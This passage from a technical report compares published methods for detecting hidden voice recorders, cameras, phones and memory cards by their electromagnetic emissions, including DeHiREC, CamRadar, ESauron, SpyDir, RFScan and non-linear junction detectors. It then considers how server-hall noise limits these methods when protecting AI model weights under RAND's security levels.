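The researchers first tried inaudible sound, but it had little effect because the microphone can produce only a limited voltage. A radio signal worked much better because it induces a voltage directly in the wire behind the microphone. In most small recorders this wire is about 3 cm long, and by the researchers' rule of thumb, a wire of that length picks up signals above roughly 500 MHz. They tested frequencies from 400 MHz to 1.5 GHz and settled on 900, 940, 980 and 1,020 MHz, each carrying a 1 kHz tone.

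DeHiREC, the resulting system, works in two stages:

1. It searches the spectrum for evenly spaced peaks at least 3 dB above the noise, and compares their spacing with a list of known ADC clock frequencies.
2. It turns on the radio signal and measures the peaks again. If they rise by at least another 3 dB, it reports a recorder.

Both stages together take about 3.8 seconds.

The second stage transmits at a measured output of about 64 mW, so radio regulations apply. Zhou and colleagues cite an American limit of 500 mW between 902 and 928 MHz, but none of their four frequencies is in that band. A commercial version might need different frequencies or a licence. A secure room's radio sensors could also pick up the signal, so the owner would have to list it as authorised.

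### Folding the spectrum

At 20 or 30 cm, the individual peaks are hard to see. DeHiREC makes them stand out by folding, a technique that astronomers use for faint periodic signals. The software cuts the spectrum into strips as wide as the expected spacing and averages them. Each strip has a peak in the same place, so averaging preserves the peaks and reduces the random noise.

The band from 20 to 150 MHz divides into 40 strips with a 3.25 MHz ADC clock, but only five with a 24 MHz clock. If the noise is independent from strip to strip, averaging the strips reduces its scatter by a factor of about 6.3 (√40) with the slower clock and about 2.2 (√5) with the faster one.

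Many chips vary their clock frequency slightly to spread their emissions and meet regulatory limits, so the peaks don't line up exactly. Zhou and colleagues' version, adaptive folding, finds the highest point in each strip and shifts the strips to align these points before averaging. The table compares its signal-to-noise ratio for the Sogou C1 with those from ordinary folding and a Fourier transform, a standard way of finding regular patterns.

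| Distance | Adaptive folding | Ordinary folding | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 36.5 dB | 26.8 dB | 22.6 dB |
| 10 cm | 22.3 dB | 9.2 dB | 3.7 dB |
| 20 cm | 12.8 dB | 3.1 dB | 1.4 dB |
| 30 cm | 7.2 dB | 1.5 dB | 0.0 dB |

The adaptive method creates a small peak even when no recorder is present, because it aligns the highest point in every strip, including points that are only noise. The 3 dB threshold and the second stage protect against this, because an accidental peak should not grow when the radio signal comes on.

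The range is so short because the adaptive result in the table falls quickly with distance, by 9.5 dB between 10 and 20 cm. At that rate it would reach the 3 dB threshold at about 41 cm, close to the measured maximum of 42 cm for this model. The wavelengths are 2 to 15 m, so the near field extends to about 30 cm at the highest frequency and 2.4 m at the lowest, and most of DeHiREC's working range is inside it.

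Extending the range from 42 cm to 3 m would require another 17 dB of sensitivity even if the signal faded as slowly as in the far field, and 27 dB if it kept falling by 9.5 dB with each doubling of distance. Averaging that ignores phase gains about 10 dB for every hundredfold increase in measuring time. DeHiREC would therefore have to measure for roughly an hour to four days instead of 1.5 seconds, and the recorder's clocks would have to stay steady throughout.

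### How DeHiREC performed

Zhou and colleagues first tested each recorder in a shielded, quiet room while playing recorded speech. They defined the maximum distance as the farthest point at which DeHiREC detected the recorder more than half the time.

| Shell | Recorders | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | 5 | 15–23 cm |
| Plastic | 6 | 30–42 cm |
| Glass | 2 | 45–55 cm |

A recorder's shell greatly affects how far away it can be detected. The plastic Sogou C1 was detected from up to 42 cm away, but the metal Newsmy XD01, which uses the same chip, was detected only up to 16 cm away.

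The main test took place in a university meeting room. In each round, a participant brought in one of the 13 recorders, sat in a marked chair and decided whether to record. After two minutes, the participant said whether it had been recording. The researchers ran 780 rounds and varied which permitted devices were on. The recorder was recording in half of the rounds.

| Permitted devices turned on | Recordings detected | False alarms |
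|---|---|---|
| None | 58 of 65 | 0 of 65 |
| One of three conference systems | 167 of 195 | 4 of 195 |
| Nine other devices | 56 of 65 | 1 of 65 |
| One conference system and nine other devices | 55 of 65 | 2 of 65 |
| Total | 336 of 390 (86%) | 7 of 390 (1.8%) |

In the study, DeHiREC had an overall success rate of 92.17% and a recall (detection probability) of 86.14% at 0.2 m. The detection probability is more useful for a secure room. The success rate also counts the rounds in which DeHiREC correctly reported no recording, so it depends on how many rounds had none. The participant still had a recorder in those rounds, and not detecting it counted as a success, although a guard enforcing a ban would want to find it.

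The 0.2 m is best understood as an upper limit on the distance in each round. The researchers kept the antenna within 20 cm of every place a recorder could be, and three of the 13 models had maximum detection distances of only 15 or 16 cm. At a full 20 cm, DeHiREC would miss those three more than half the time.

Zhou and colleagues compiled the first stage's list of ADC clock frequencies from the same 13 recorders they used to test DeHiREC. A new model should still match if its clock frequency is close to one on the list, and several models shared a frequency of 24 MHz. But a model with a different frequency could fail the comparison even if its peaks were strong, so the results don't show how well DeHiREC would find an unfamiliar recorder.

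The speech and lectures recorded in the tests were also loud, at roughly 80 to 87 dBA, compared with around 60 dBA for ordinary conversation. In a separate experiment with six volume levels, loudness made almost no difference to detection at 10 cm. But many recorders can start automatically when they detect a voice, and one of these would be on standby in an empty room. A team using this method at night would therefore need to play speech while it searched.

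### Permitted devices, phones and metal cases

Zhou and colleagues also tested 21 other electronic devices, one at a time, at 10 cm in the shielded room. The meeting-room test included 12 of them, with at most ten on at once, so the published success rate doesn't apply to a room with all 21 running.

Three conference systems caused all the false alarms in the individual tests, and each did so in 25–30% of its runs. Two of them contained chips from the same series as one of the recorders. A conference system is a microphone attached to an ADC, so DeHiREC was detecting the right kind of circuit in a permitted device. Two smart speakers also emitted recorder-like peaks, but they responded to the radio signal only when the antenna was about 3 cm away. Earphones and loudspeakers passed the first stage and failed the second, as the researchers had intended.

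The owner can reduce these alarms by measuring the permitted devices in advance, moving them away from the antennas or turning them off during a check. But if the software uses the advance measurements to ignore every signal that resembles the conference system's, it may also ignore a hidden recorder with the same type of chip.

The phones and laptops never set off DeHiREC, even while they were recording sound. Zhou and colleagues think better electromagnetic design and a separate ADC chip keep these devices' emissions low. This prevents false alarms, but the method also can't find a phone used as a voice recorder. If that phone is in flight mode with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth off, the room's radio sensors can't find it either.

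Metal also limits the method, because emissions this weak can't get through a continuous metal layer at a useful strength. In tests at 5 cm with the 13 recorders completely enclosed, DeHiREC found none in two types of covering and four in a third. The DeHiREC paper points out that the same physics applies to every method based on emissions. The door is a better place to check for a metal container, because a metal detector or an X-ray machine detects the container itself.

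Zhou and colleagues designed DeHiREC to detect recorders that attendees bring to a meeting, using an antenna near each seat. This is practical in a boardroom with fixed chairs, but they concede that it would work less well where a recorder could be anywhere in the room. A circle with a radius of 20 cm covers about 0.13 square metres, so checking the 120 square metres of wall, floor and ceiling in the earlier NLJD example would take more than 900 positions. At 3.8 seconds each, the measurements alone would take about an hour, and the circles would have to overlap to avoid gaps, which would add more positions.

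### Why cameras are easier

Hidden cameras that save video to a memory card do not transmit either, but researchers have detected them from much farther away than audio recorders. One reason is that cameras handle more data. Raw high-definition video at 30 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel is about 750 million bits a second, about a thousand times as much as one channel of good-quality sound, so a camera needs faster clocks and more memory activity.

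A higher frequency also helps. A circuit a few centimetres long is a very poor antenna at 100 MHz, where the wavelength is 3 m, but a much better one at 850 MHz, where it is 35 cm. At 850 MHz, the near field ends about 6 cm from the source. Beyond that, the signal weakens by only 6 dB each time the distance doubles in free space.

*CamRadar* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) identifies a camera by the emissions from its clock. The output of the image sensor changes the strength of these emissions, so they vary with the frame rate and the content of each frame. The system finds a suspicious clock signal, changes the light in the room and checks whether the signal changes too. In tests with 19 cameras, it detected 93% at 10 cm, 87% at 20 cm, 79% at 30 cm and 71% at 40 cm. Like DeHiREC, it is a tool for checking suspicious objects up close.

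The false positive rate was 3.95%, averaged over all distances in what the researchers call extreme test conditions. Each check takes 16.75 seconds, so checking 100 objects would take about 28 minutes and produce about four false alarms at that false positive rate.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eye of Sauron*, measured emissions from the camera's working memory instead. To compress video, a camera compares each frame with earlier ones, constantly reading from and writing to this memory. A sudden change of scene increases this activity and strengthens the emissions. Their system, ESauron, flashes a strobe light to cause such a change and looks for the increase. Most of the energy lies within about 1 MHz of the memory's clock frequency (around 850 MHz in one example), in peaks about 31 kHz apart, which the software adds together.

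Zhang and colleagues tested 50 cameras, including miniature spy cameras, webcams and home security cameras. They report 100% accuracy after four flashes and a range of more than 20 m, even with obstacles. They attribute the shorter range of DeHiREC and CamRadar to the weaker emissions of an ADC. ESauron can also use the increase in signal strength to guide the user to the camera.

A range of 20 m would cover almost any meeting room, but the strobe works only because cameras respond to light, so the result gives no reason to expect similar success with a voice recorder. The researchers suggest that others in the room keep still or leave during the search, since their movements also change the camera's view. Permitted webcams also respond to the strobe, so the system has to tell cameras apart by small differences in their memory clocks.

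### Finding the direction of a leak

SpyDir, the camera-locating system from the first part of this report, calculates the direction the emissions come from. Chen and colleagues use eight antennas that share one receiver input through a fast switch, plus a reference antenna on a second input. The software compares the phase of each of the eight signals with the reference, and the differences show the direction, as they do for a phone, even though nobody knows the exact waveform in advance.

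Indoor reflections make the signal arrive from several directions at once. SpyDir searches for the smallest set of directions that explains the measurements, on the assumption that only a few matter. It also delays one antenna's signal relative to the other's, then reverses the delay and compares the two results. If they differ, another device is probably leaking at the same frequency, and the software repeats the calculation with a different part of the recording.

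In the location test, Chen and colleagues placed a camera at five positions in a 5 by 5 m laboratory with many other electronic devices in it. They took bearings from five places and calculated where the bearings crossed. The errors ranged from 5 to 46 cm. They report an average of 19.86 cm, although the five errors they list average about 20.5 cm. Either average is small enough for a searcher to find the right shelf. Two established methods of finding a signal's direction were off by an average of 2 to 3 m in the same test.

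SpyDir reaches farther than DeHiREC partly because cameras emit stronger signals, and partly because it collects signals for 50 seconds per measurement, compared with 1.5 seconds in each DeHiREC stage. SpyDir also uses a delay to separate the signal from the correlated noise of its antennas. Without the delay, the average error in direction rose from 6.3 to 63.4 degrees, which would make SpyDir useless.

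For planning a search, 2 m is a safer figure than the often-quoted range of 3.6 m. Chen and colleagues define the 3.6 m range by a direction error of less than 20 degrees, which at that distance could put the camera 1.3 m from its estimated position. In their range test, the direction was reliable only up to about 2 m and became much worse at 2.25 m. Elsewhere in the study, they give 2 m as the practical range.

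SpyDir also needs another system to find the camera's clock frequency first. Chen and colleagues tested only two camera models, and they describe microphones, which leak much less, as an unsolved problem. SpyDir's accuracy in locating cameras is therefore weak evidence of how well it would locate a voice recorder.

### Comparing the room with an earlier recording

In *Revealing Hidden IoT Devices through Passive Detection, Fingerprinting, and Localization*, Sun, Givehchian and Bharadia (2025) avoid both strobe lights and radio stimulation, arguing that an eavesdropper could notice such signals and that the signals also stimulate permitted devices. Their system, RFScan, records the spectrum from 3 MHz to 1 GHz before a hidden device arrives and again later. It averages repeated scans, subtracts the first recording from the second, and looks for new evenly spaced peaks. It then removes any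 peak close in frequency to one in the original recording.

The researchers report an average detection accuracy of about 95%, a maximum range of 9.8 feet (3 m) and an average location error of 2.62 feet (80 cm). A neural network also identifies the type of device from its emissions. If the emissions match nothing in the training data, the network can label the device as new.

This method suits a room that someone has just searched thoroughly. The staff can record the spectrum before a meeting and scan again once the visitors have sat down. But if a hidden device was already running during the first scan, the subtraction removes its emissions along with those of the permitted equipment. A laptop that a visitor is allowed to bring shows up as new. The second subtraction can also remove a hidden device's peak if it is close to a permitted device's peak, although it is unlikely to remove every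 peak from a device that has many.

The four camera systems can't simply be ranked by range, because ESauron's 20 m comes from tests with a directional antenna and a strobe, SpyDir's 3.6 m depends on an allowed error in direction, and CamRadar's detection rate falls gradually with distance. Researchers tested all four on devices they had chosen and knew were running. None of the published accuracies is a rate of false alarms per day, which a guard would need to know before leaving such a system on in a secure room where people come and go with permitted laptops.

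### When the power is off

Without power, a recorder's clocks stop and it emits no signal, so more averaging or a better antenna won't help. The main instrument left is the non-linear junction detector (NLJD), which works only close to the device.

*World's Smallest Voice Recorder?*, by Murray Associates, describes a test of an NLJD on a miniature recorder. The company sells sweeps and was testing its own methods. The recorder, a TileRec, is about 39 mm square and 5 mm thick, has an aluminium case and costs about $60. It holds 145 hours of sound and runs for up to 24 hours on a charge. The testers held the detector 3 to 4 inches (8 to 10 cm) away to represent a recorder inside another object.

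At 50% power, the detector barely registered the TileRec. At 90–100% power, it found the recorder, although the company stresses that the operator's skill was still critical. The company also found the TileRec harder to detect than the other recorders it tried. The article does not say whether the recorder was on, how many attempts the testers made or how often the detector gave a false alarm. It shows that detection is possible at this distance, but gives no detection probability.

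The result fits the range law for the second harmonic. If the dial is proportional to transmitted power, halving the power reduces the range by about 20%, for example from 10 to 8 cm. A recorder just within range at full power would then be barely detectable at half power.

A range of 10 cm makes a room search slower than the earlier estimate of 100 minutes. Suppose the operator keeps the antenna against the wall and the recorder is 8 cm behind the surface. The antenna can then pass no more than 6 cm to either side of it, because

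$$\sqrt{10^2 - 8^2} = 6\ \text{cm}.$$

Each pass covers a strip 12 cm wide instead of 20 cm, and one complete pass over the room takes almost three hours.

Memory cards are harder still, because they are smaller. A simple estimate treats the circuit as a short antenna. The voltage it picks up is proportional to its length, and the second-harmonic current is proportional to the square of that voltage. A shorter circuit also radiates less well, which costs another factor of the length squared in power. Altogether, the returned power varies as

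$$P_2 \propto \frac{L^6}{R^6},$$

where *L* is the length of the circuit and *R* the distance. The range is then proportional to *L*. If a detector finds a 39 mm recorder at 10 cm, it would find an otherwise similar circuit the length of a 15 mm microSD card at about 4 cm.

This is only a rough guide, because at 4 cm a 900 MHz detector works in the near field, where the range law no longer holds. A card's plastic case also blocks much less of the signal than the TileRec's aluminium, and the chip and its wiring affect the result too. An owner who needs a reliable figure should hide several types of card in the room's actual furniture and have an operator search for them without knowing where they are.

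A hand search does not depend on a signal, but a memory card is small enough to fit in many places a searcher would overlook. A card can receive new data only while connected to a powered reader, so in a room full of computers, disabling unused ports and logging every new storage device may reveal the card's use sooner than a sweep would find the card.

### Dogs trained to find storage devices

Some police forces use dogs that recognise the smell of chemicals found in electronic storage devices, particularly triphenylphosphine oxide. The smell doesn't depend on power, clocks or radio, so a dog can search for an unpowered memory card as easily as for a running recorder. But air has to carry the scent out of the hiding place, and a dog's range varies with airflow and how long the object has been there.

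An alert shows that the chemical is probably present, but not whether the device is permitted. In an office with computers on every desk, the team would therefore have to remove the permitted devices first or check every alert by hand. This is less of a problem in a house or an empty boardroom.

Before relying on a dog, an owner should ask for the results of blind trials, in which neither the handler nor anyone else in the room knows where the devices are. The trials should include rooms with no device, because handlers can unintentionally prompt an alert. The number of hidden devices also matters, because a dog with an 86% chance of finding each one would still find all of 20 about one time in twenty.

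### Demonstrated distances

In tests, these devices have been detected, mostly at close range. Cameras are the main exception and have been detected from farther away. The table lists the distances for each device state and detection method.

| Device and state | Method | Distance | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recorder, recording | Emissions and radio stimulus (DeHiREC) | 15–55 cm, depending on the model | Shielded room, detected more than half the time |
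| Voice recorder, recording | Emissions and radio stimulus (DeHiREC) | Within 20 cm | Meeting room, 86% detected |
| Camera, recording | Clock emissions and changing light (CamRadar) | 40 cm | 71% detected |
| Camera, recording | Direction of emissions (SpyDir) | About 2 m, or 3.6 m with larger errors | Two camera models, clock frequency already known |
| Various small devices, on | Comparison with an earlier recording (RFScan) | Up to 3 m | Earlier recording made without the device |
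| Camera, recording | Memory emissions and a strobe light (ESauron) | More than 20 m | 50 cameras |
| TileRec recorder, power state not specified | NLJD | 8–10 cm | Sweep company's own test, near full power |
| Small household electronics, no power | NLJD | About 35 cm | Nine devices detected in a flat by Perez and colleagues |
| Memory card, no power | NLJD | About 4 cm | Rough estimate from the TileRec result, not a measurement |

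## What does the electromagnetic noise of a server hall do to detection?

Researchers measured most of the distances above in laboratories, homes and meeting rooms. A server hall is much harder to search. It has long rows of racks (metal cabinets about 2 m tall), each holding up to a few dozen servers that run day and night. A sweep team can unplug a conference telephone, but the owner of a hall full of AI processors will rarely shut it down for a search.

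The owner of a server hall also worries about different devices than the owner of a boardroom does. Few people hold secret conversations next to thousands of fans, so voice recorders matter less, and the secret to protect is data. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that some frontier models already took up 1 TB or more, and shops sell 1 TB memory cards. The owner therefore mainly wants to find storage media, phones, and any radio that someone has attached to a server.

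### Where the noise comes from

A server's power supply converts mains electricity to a low voltage by switching current on and off, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of times a second. The harmonics reach tens of megahertz, and much of this noise flows back into the building's wiring. Sen Gupta (2023) used a single voltage sensor to pick up the noise of ten servers through the power network and estimate how much power each was using, with an average error below about 7%. The noise of each supply is therefore distinct enough to separate, at least among ten. But the noise also covers the frequencies at which a sweep team looks for a bug that transmits over the mains, and a hall may have thousands of supplies.

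Clocks emit noise in the next part of the spectrum. Many servers distribute a 100 MHz reference clock, which has harmonics up to several gigahertz. Memory that makes 4,800 million transfers a second uses a 2.4 GHz clock, at the edge of a Wi-Fi band. Network links are faster still. In *Analysis on Extraction of Potential Radiated Emission Limit line for Data Center Equipment*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied optical modules that emit at 10.31, 12.89 and 25.78 GHz, above the range of most detectors.

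The cables make the noise worse. At 100 MHz a circuit board is a poor antenna, but a 1.5 m cable is half a wavelength long and radiates well. A small noise current that leaks onto the cable can produce a stronger signal than the board does.

| Source | Main frequencies | Searches it disturbs most |
|---|---|---|
| Switching power supplies | Tens of kilohertz to about 30 MHz | Checks of mains and telephone wiring |
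| Reference clocks and their harmonics | 25 or 100 MHz up to several gigahertz | Searches for emissions from recorders and cameras |
| Memory clocks | About 1 to 3 GHz | Energy detection near the phone and Wi-Fi bands |
| Fast network links | 10 GHz and above | Few |
| Permitted radios, access points and wireless sensors | Mostly 400 MHz to 6 GHz | Energy detection of phones and bugs |

### How much noise the law allows

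Regulators limit what each product may emit. According to *Making EMI*, a guide to emissions testing, tests of noise on the mains typically cover 9 kHz to 30 MHz, and tests of noise in the air start at 30 MHz. Servers for commercial sites usually have to meet the Class A limits, which are looser than those for homes. The table compares the American limits, from eCFR's *Radiated emission limits*, with those of the international standard CISPR 32, from EMC's *EN 55032 / CISPR 32 Class A RE Limits*. Field strengths are in dBµV/m, or decibels relative to one microvolt per metre.

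| Frequency | FCC Part 15, at 10 m | CISPR 32, at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MHz | 39 dBµV/m | 40 dBµV/m |
| 100 MHz | 44 dBµV/m | 40 dBµV/m |
| 500 MHz | 46 dBµV/m | 47 dBµV/m |
| 2 GHz | 50 dBµV/m | 46 dBµV/m |
| 5 GHz | 50 dBµV/m | 50 dBµV/m |

Above 1 GHz, CISPR sets its limits for a distance of 3 m. The last two CISPR figures are its average limits, converted to 10 m assuming that field strength is inversely proportional to distance.

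These limits protect radio and television reception, but they allow emissions much stronger than those a search for hidden devices may need to detect. A server that just meets the 47 dBµV/m limit at 500 MHz emits about 0.17 microwatts at that frequency, roughly 170 times as much as the one-nanowatt leak in the first part of this report. At 10 m, a simple antenna receives −84 dBm from it. A receiver with a bandwidth of 120 kHz, which CISPR uses below 1 GHz, and a noise figure of 9 dB has a noise floor of −114 dBm, so the signal from a single compliant server can be 30 dB above the receiver's own noise.

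The limits also apply to each product, not to the hall. An owner can install a thousand compliant servers without breaking any of them.

### Few measurements from real halls

Published measurements of the field inside working data centres are scarce. The nearest evidence comes from tests of single devices and from models.

Peng and colleagues measured 155 data-centre devices between 10 and 40 GHz. They also simulated a router with one to 15 line cards, the boards that carry its network connections. They report three averages of about 62, 62 and 74 dBµV/m at 3 m, which appear to come from the simulations. The American limit corresponds to 60 dBµV/m at that distance. These figures are little help in estimating the noise in an aisle at 100 MHz, because the simulated router was simplified and the frequencies are far above those of recorders and most phone signals.

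A full simulation of a server hall is impractical because the hall is so much larger than the wavelength. Sun et al. (2021) simplify the problem in *Estimating Electromagnetic Emissions from a Site Installation with Multiple Racks*. They measure the emissions of one rack and model it as a set of small equivalent sources. They then group the other racks by radiation pattern, model one rack from each group, and add up the contributions, including waves that scatter from rack to rack. This could help an owner plan where to put sensors, but someone still has to check the prediction with an antenna in the aisle.

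### What 20 dB of noise does to range

Without field data, a simple example has to do. Suppose one server sets the noise level in a test room, and a hall has 100 identical servers, all independent and all at the same distance from the receiver. Their powers add, so the noise rises by

$$10\log_{10} 100 = 20\ \text{dB}.$$

The hidden device's signal now has to be 100 times stronger at the receiver, which means that the receiver has to move closer. If the received power falls as $1/r^n$, the new range is

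$$r_{\text{hall}} = \frac{r_{\text{test}}}{100^{1/n}}.$$

The range shrinks by a factor of 10 in free space, where *n* is 2, but by a factor of only about 2.2 deep in the near field, where *n* is 6. The table applies this to SpyDir, which locates cameras, and DeHiREC, which detects voice recorders.

| System and reported range | Assumed fall in power | Range with 20 dB more noise |
|---|---|---|
| SpyDir, up to 3.6 m | 1/r² | 36 cm |
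| SpyDir, practical range of 2 m | 1/r² | 20 cm |
| DeHiREC, 20 cm | 1/r⁶ | 9 cm |
| DeHiREC, 20 cm | 9.5 dB per doubling, as measured for one recorder | 5 cm |

The camera system loses its main advantage, the ability to search a room from a few positions. DeHiREC loses less because its range was already so short. The last DeHiREC row is probably more realistic than the one above it, since the measured signal fell less steeply than the ideal near-field law predicts.

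Real servers stand at different distances from the receiver, and the nearest ones matter most. If each square metre of floor holds one source, starting 1 m from the receiver, then each time the distance doubles, the next ring of floor contains four times as many sources. Each source delivers only a quarter of the power, so every ring adds the same amount of noise. A hall that extends 32 m in every direction is then about 13 dB noisier than a single source at 1 m. Extending it to 64 m quadruples the number of servers but adds less than 1 dB. Racks also block some of the noise from distant rows, so a searcher can expect much the same difficulty in a medium-sized hall as in a huge one.

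Recovering the lost 20 dB by averaging without phase information would take 10,000 times as long, extending SpyDir's 50-second measurement to almost six days. This estimate assumes that the noise is random, but a server's clock signal can be as steady as a camera's.

### Gaps in the noise

Server noise is uneven across the spectrum, which helps the searcher. If a recorder's peaks are 3.25 MHz apart between 20 and 150 MHz, the software has 40 strips of spectrum to average. Servers that emit at multiples of 25 MHz would put six sharp lines in that band and spoil at most six strips. Discarding those leaves 34 and reduces the benefit of averaging only from a factor of 6.3 to 5.8.

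However, many clocks vary in frequency. Zhou and colleagues put the usual variation at up to 8% either way, which would spread the six lines across 72 of the 130 MHz, more than half the band. Server clocks usually vary much less, often by about 0.5%, so how much of the band the lines cover depends on the equipment in the hall.

DeHiREC would also need new software, because it aligns the strips by the highest point in each, and that point may well belong to a server. The software would have to remove known server lines before aligning the strips, and this would also remove any recorder peaks that coincide with those lines.

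### Phones between the racks

A phone is the easiest device to find in a hall, because it transmits far more power than a server leaks. In an extreme case near 1 GHz, 100 servers stand 10 m from a sensor and each emits the full CISPR limit across a 5 MHz channel. Together they deliver about −54 dBm to the sensor. The signal from a phone transmitting 100 mW at the same distance arrives at −32 dBm, which is 22 dB stronger. At 1 mW, the phone's signal would be less than 2 dB stronger, and an energy detector could easily miss it.

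A decoder does better than an energy detector, partly because it can filter out the parts of the channel that the phone's message doesn't occupy. If the message occupies 180 kHz, the receiver collects 14 dB less noise. The decoder also looks for patterns that a server doesn't produce by accident. Epiq Solutions, which sells decoding sensors, complains that energy detectors raise alarms that guards trace to a microwave oven or a server room. The company has an interest in the comparison, but the noise calculation also favors decoders.

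Metal is often a bigger problem than noise. A row of closed racks is nearly a metal wall, and a phone's signal may reach a sensor in the next aisle mainly through reflections and gaps. Assuming each row weakens the signal by 20 dB, the signal from the 100 mW phone arrives at −52 dBm through one row and −72 dBm through two. Sensors on a high ceiling can avoid some of this loss because they have a line of sight down into the aisles, unless panels close the aisles off to control airflow.

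Reflections help detection because waves that bounce around the hall can reach a sensor with no direct view of the phone. They also make the phone harder to locate, since the strongest wave may come from the end of a row instead of directly from the phone. A sensor in every aisle can at least show which aisle has the strongest signal, and a guard can walk that aisle in a minute or so. A map of signal strengths would go out of date whenever staff replace a rack.

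Network coverage in the hall also affects how strongly a phone transmits. Coverage may be poor or absent deep inside a metal building, so some owners install indoor antennas to let maintenance staff make calls. A phone close to one of these antennas may need to transmit at only 0.01 mW, which a receiver 10 m away would pick up at −72 dBm. The antennas make phones harder to detect by their radio signals, although they also ensure that phones register with the network. An owner who bans phones from the hall has little reason to provide coverage there.

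### Recorders, cameras and storage

Recorders and many cameras leak signals at frequencies where servers also emit, and these signals are weak even in a quiet room. DeHiREC's second stage uses a radio signal to strengthen the recorder's emissions, which could in principle distinguish them from the servers'. But servers, like recorders, contain analog-to-digital converters, which they use to measure temperature and voltage, and Zhou and colleagues tested the system with conference equipment and other small devices, not racks. Their method also assumes that the locations and emissions of permitted devices are known, which is much easier to ensure in a boardroom than in a hall where technicians replace parts every day.

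A storage device plugged into a server is even harder to detect, because its emissions mix with the server's from centimetres away and the server's metal case surrounds both. Checking the server's log of new drives is a better way to find the device, but the log won't reveal a card in someone's pocket.

### Nonlinear junction detectors near racks

A nonlinear junction detector (NLJD) gets a return from every rack, so it can't show whether a rack contains an extra circuit. It may still work on the walls, floor and ceiling of the hall, because the second harmonic falls steeply with distance.

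If a rack returns a million times as much as a small recorder at the same distance, then under the sixth-power law the two returns are equal when the rack is ten times as far away. With the antenna 10 cm from the recorder, a rack 1 m away would match it, and many aisles are only a little wider than that. If the antenna is pointed away from the rack so that its gain in that direction is 10 dB lower, the rack's return falls by 30 dB, because the transmitting gain counts twice and the receiving gain once. The rack then matches the recorder at about 32 cm.

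The detector's signal could also disturb the servers. According to IBM's *Electromagnetic compatibility*, most of its products tolerate radio fields of 3 V/m, and stronger fields might cause problems. The company also wants hand-held transmitters and phones in computer rooms under control. In free space, a transmitter with an effective power *P* in watts produces a field of

$$E = \frac{\sqrt{30P}}{r}\ \text{V/m}$$

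at a distance of *r* metres. The strongest commercial detector discussed earlier has an effective power of about 10 W, which gives 17 V/m at 1 m and stays above 3 V/m out to almost 6 m.

Some equipment is tougher than that. Peng and colleagues exposed a router's line card to 26 V/m for more than six hours, and it kept working without any loss of traffic. However, they tested at 12.89 and 25.78 GHz, more than ten times the frequency of a typical NLJD. Before a team uses an NLJD near live racks, the owner should ask the manufacturer about the detector's exact frequency and power.

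### Ways to cope, and their costs

The most obvious improvement for detecting phones is to switch from energy alarms to decoding, which removes nearly all alarms caused by clocks and power supplies. An owner who keeps some energy detectors to find bugs with their own signal formats has to set the thresholds above the hall's noise, which shortens the detectors' range.

Staff can detect new signals by comparing the hall's spectrum with a recording made when the hall was known to be clean. They have to compare individual spectral lines, because total power barely changes when a device is added. Adding one more equal source to 100 raises the total by 1%, or 0.04 dB, and an ordinary change in the servers' workload could easily hide that. The staff therefore need clean recordings at several levels of load, and new ones after each change of equipment.

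A list of permitted wireless devices is easy to set up but tedious to maintain. The list becomes much shorter if the owner removes Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware from the servers. In a hall with no authorised transmitters, any decoded Wi-Fi frame that came from inside is suspicious, and the guards don't have to check its address against a list.

More sensors can make up for a shorter range, but the floor area each one covers shrinks with the square of its range, so a tenfold loss of range means 100 times as many sensors. One or two per aisle may be enough to detect phones. Detecting recorders this way is not feasible on any large scale. The meeting room in the earlier example needed more than 900 DeHiREC positions to cover its surfaces, and would need over 4,400 with a range of 9 cm.

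If noise comes evenly from all sides, a directional antenna strengthens a signal from one direction without collecting more noise in total. With 10 dB of gain, SpyDir's reduced range would grow from 36 cm to about 1.1 m. However, the search takes longer because the operator has to point the antenna in many directions. Voice recorders emit at 20 to 150 MHz, and at those frequencies an antenna with that much gain would be metres long and difficult to turn in an aisle.

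Shielding the hall keeps the servers' noise out of neighbouring rooms, such as a boardroom, where instruments then have a better chance of finding a recorder. If the hall would otherwise raise the boardroom's noise by 20 dB, a wall that blocks 40 dB makes the increase negligible. But the shield also reflects the servers' noise back into the hall and cuts a hidden phone off from its network. The builders have to filter every cable that passes through the shield and fit metal honeycomb over the cooling vents, which is much easier in a new building than in a working hall.

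The most practical solution is often to search visitors in a quiet room at the entrance, away from the racks. There, a guard can use a metal detector on visitors and an X-ray machine or an NLJD on their belongings, with the instrument only centimetres from its target. Vendors already sell equipment for this. MSP Channel's *Orion DataGuard enhances security for hyperscale data centres* describes an entry system that combines identity checks with detection of weapons and digital media, but the trade report is not evidence of how often the system finds a memory card.

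At one minute per person, searching 300 entrants a day takes five hours of a guard's time, and searching people on the way out doubles that. Replacement servers and discarded drives also have to be checked. An NLJD can't distinguish a hidden device from the legitimate semiconductors that fill this equipment, so inspectors need X-ray images of known-good equipment for comparison, as the NSA had for the typewriters. An entrance search also can't find a device that is already inside.

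### Guidance for AI data centres

RAND's 2024 report is the main starting point for guidance on protecting model weights. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it, and explicit measures against hidden devices start at SL3.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures against unauthorised devices |
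|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Meticulous sweeps for devices, for example monthly, and for intruders, for example hourly |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | No laptops, phones or USB sticks inside or near the protected area |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Routine, rigorous device inspections and supervised access for everyone |

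At SL4, RAND also recommends removing cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and antennas from permitted equipment, and removing USB ports or filling them with epoxy. This is meant to limit how data can leave, but it also makes radio monitoring easier. SL4 further requires protection against the simplest attacks that read data from a computer's unintended emissions. Devices that store the weights should not share a room with untrusted equipment or stand near a thin wall bordering an untrusted space. At SL5, the owner disables most communication at the hardware level and provides protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information.

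These recommendations are based on published research, official and industry reports, and interviews with 31 experts, not on trials of detectors in server halls. The SL3 entry gives a suggested sweep frequency but no instrument or detection probability. A sweep among live racks will probably miss some devices, and even a monthly sweep that found every device would leave one planted at a random time in place for about two weeks on average.

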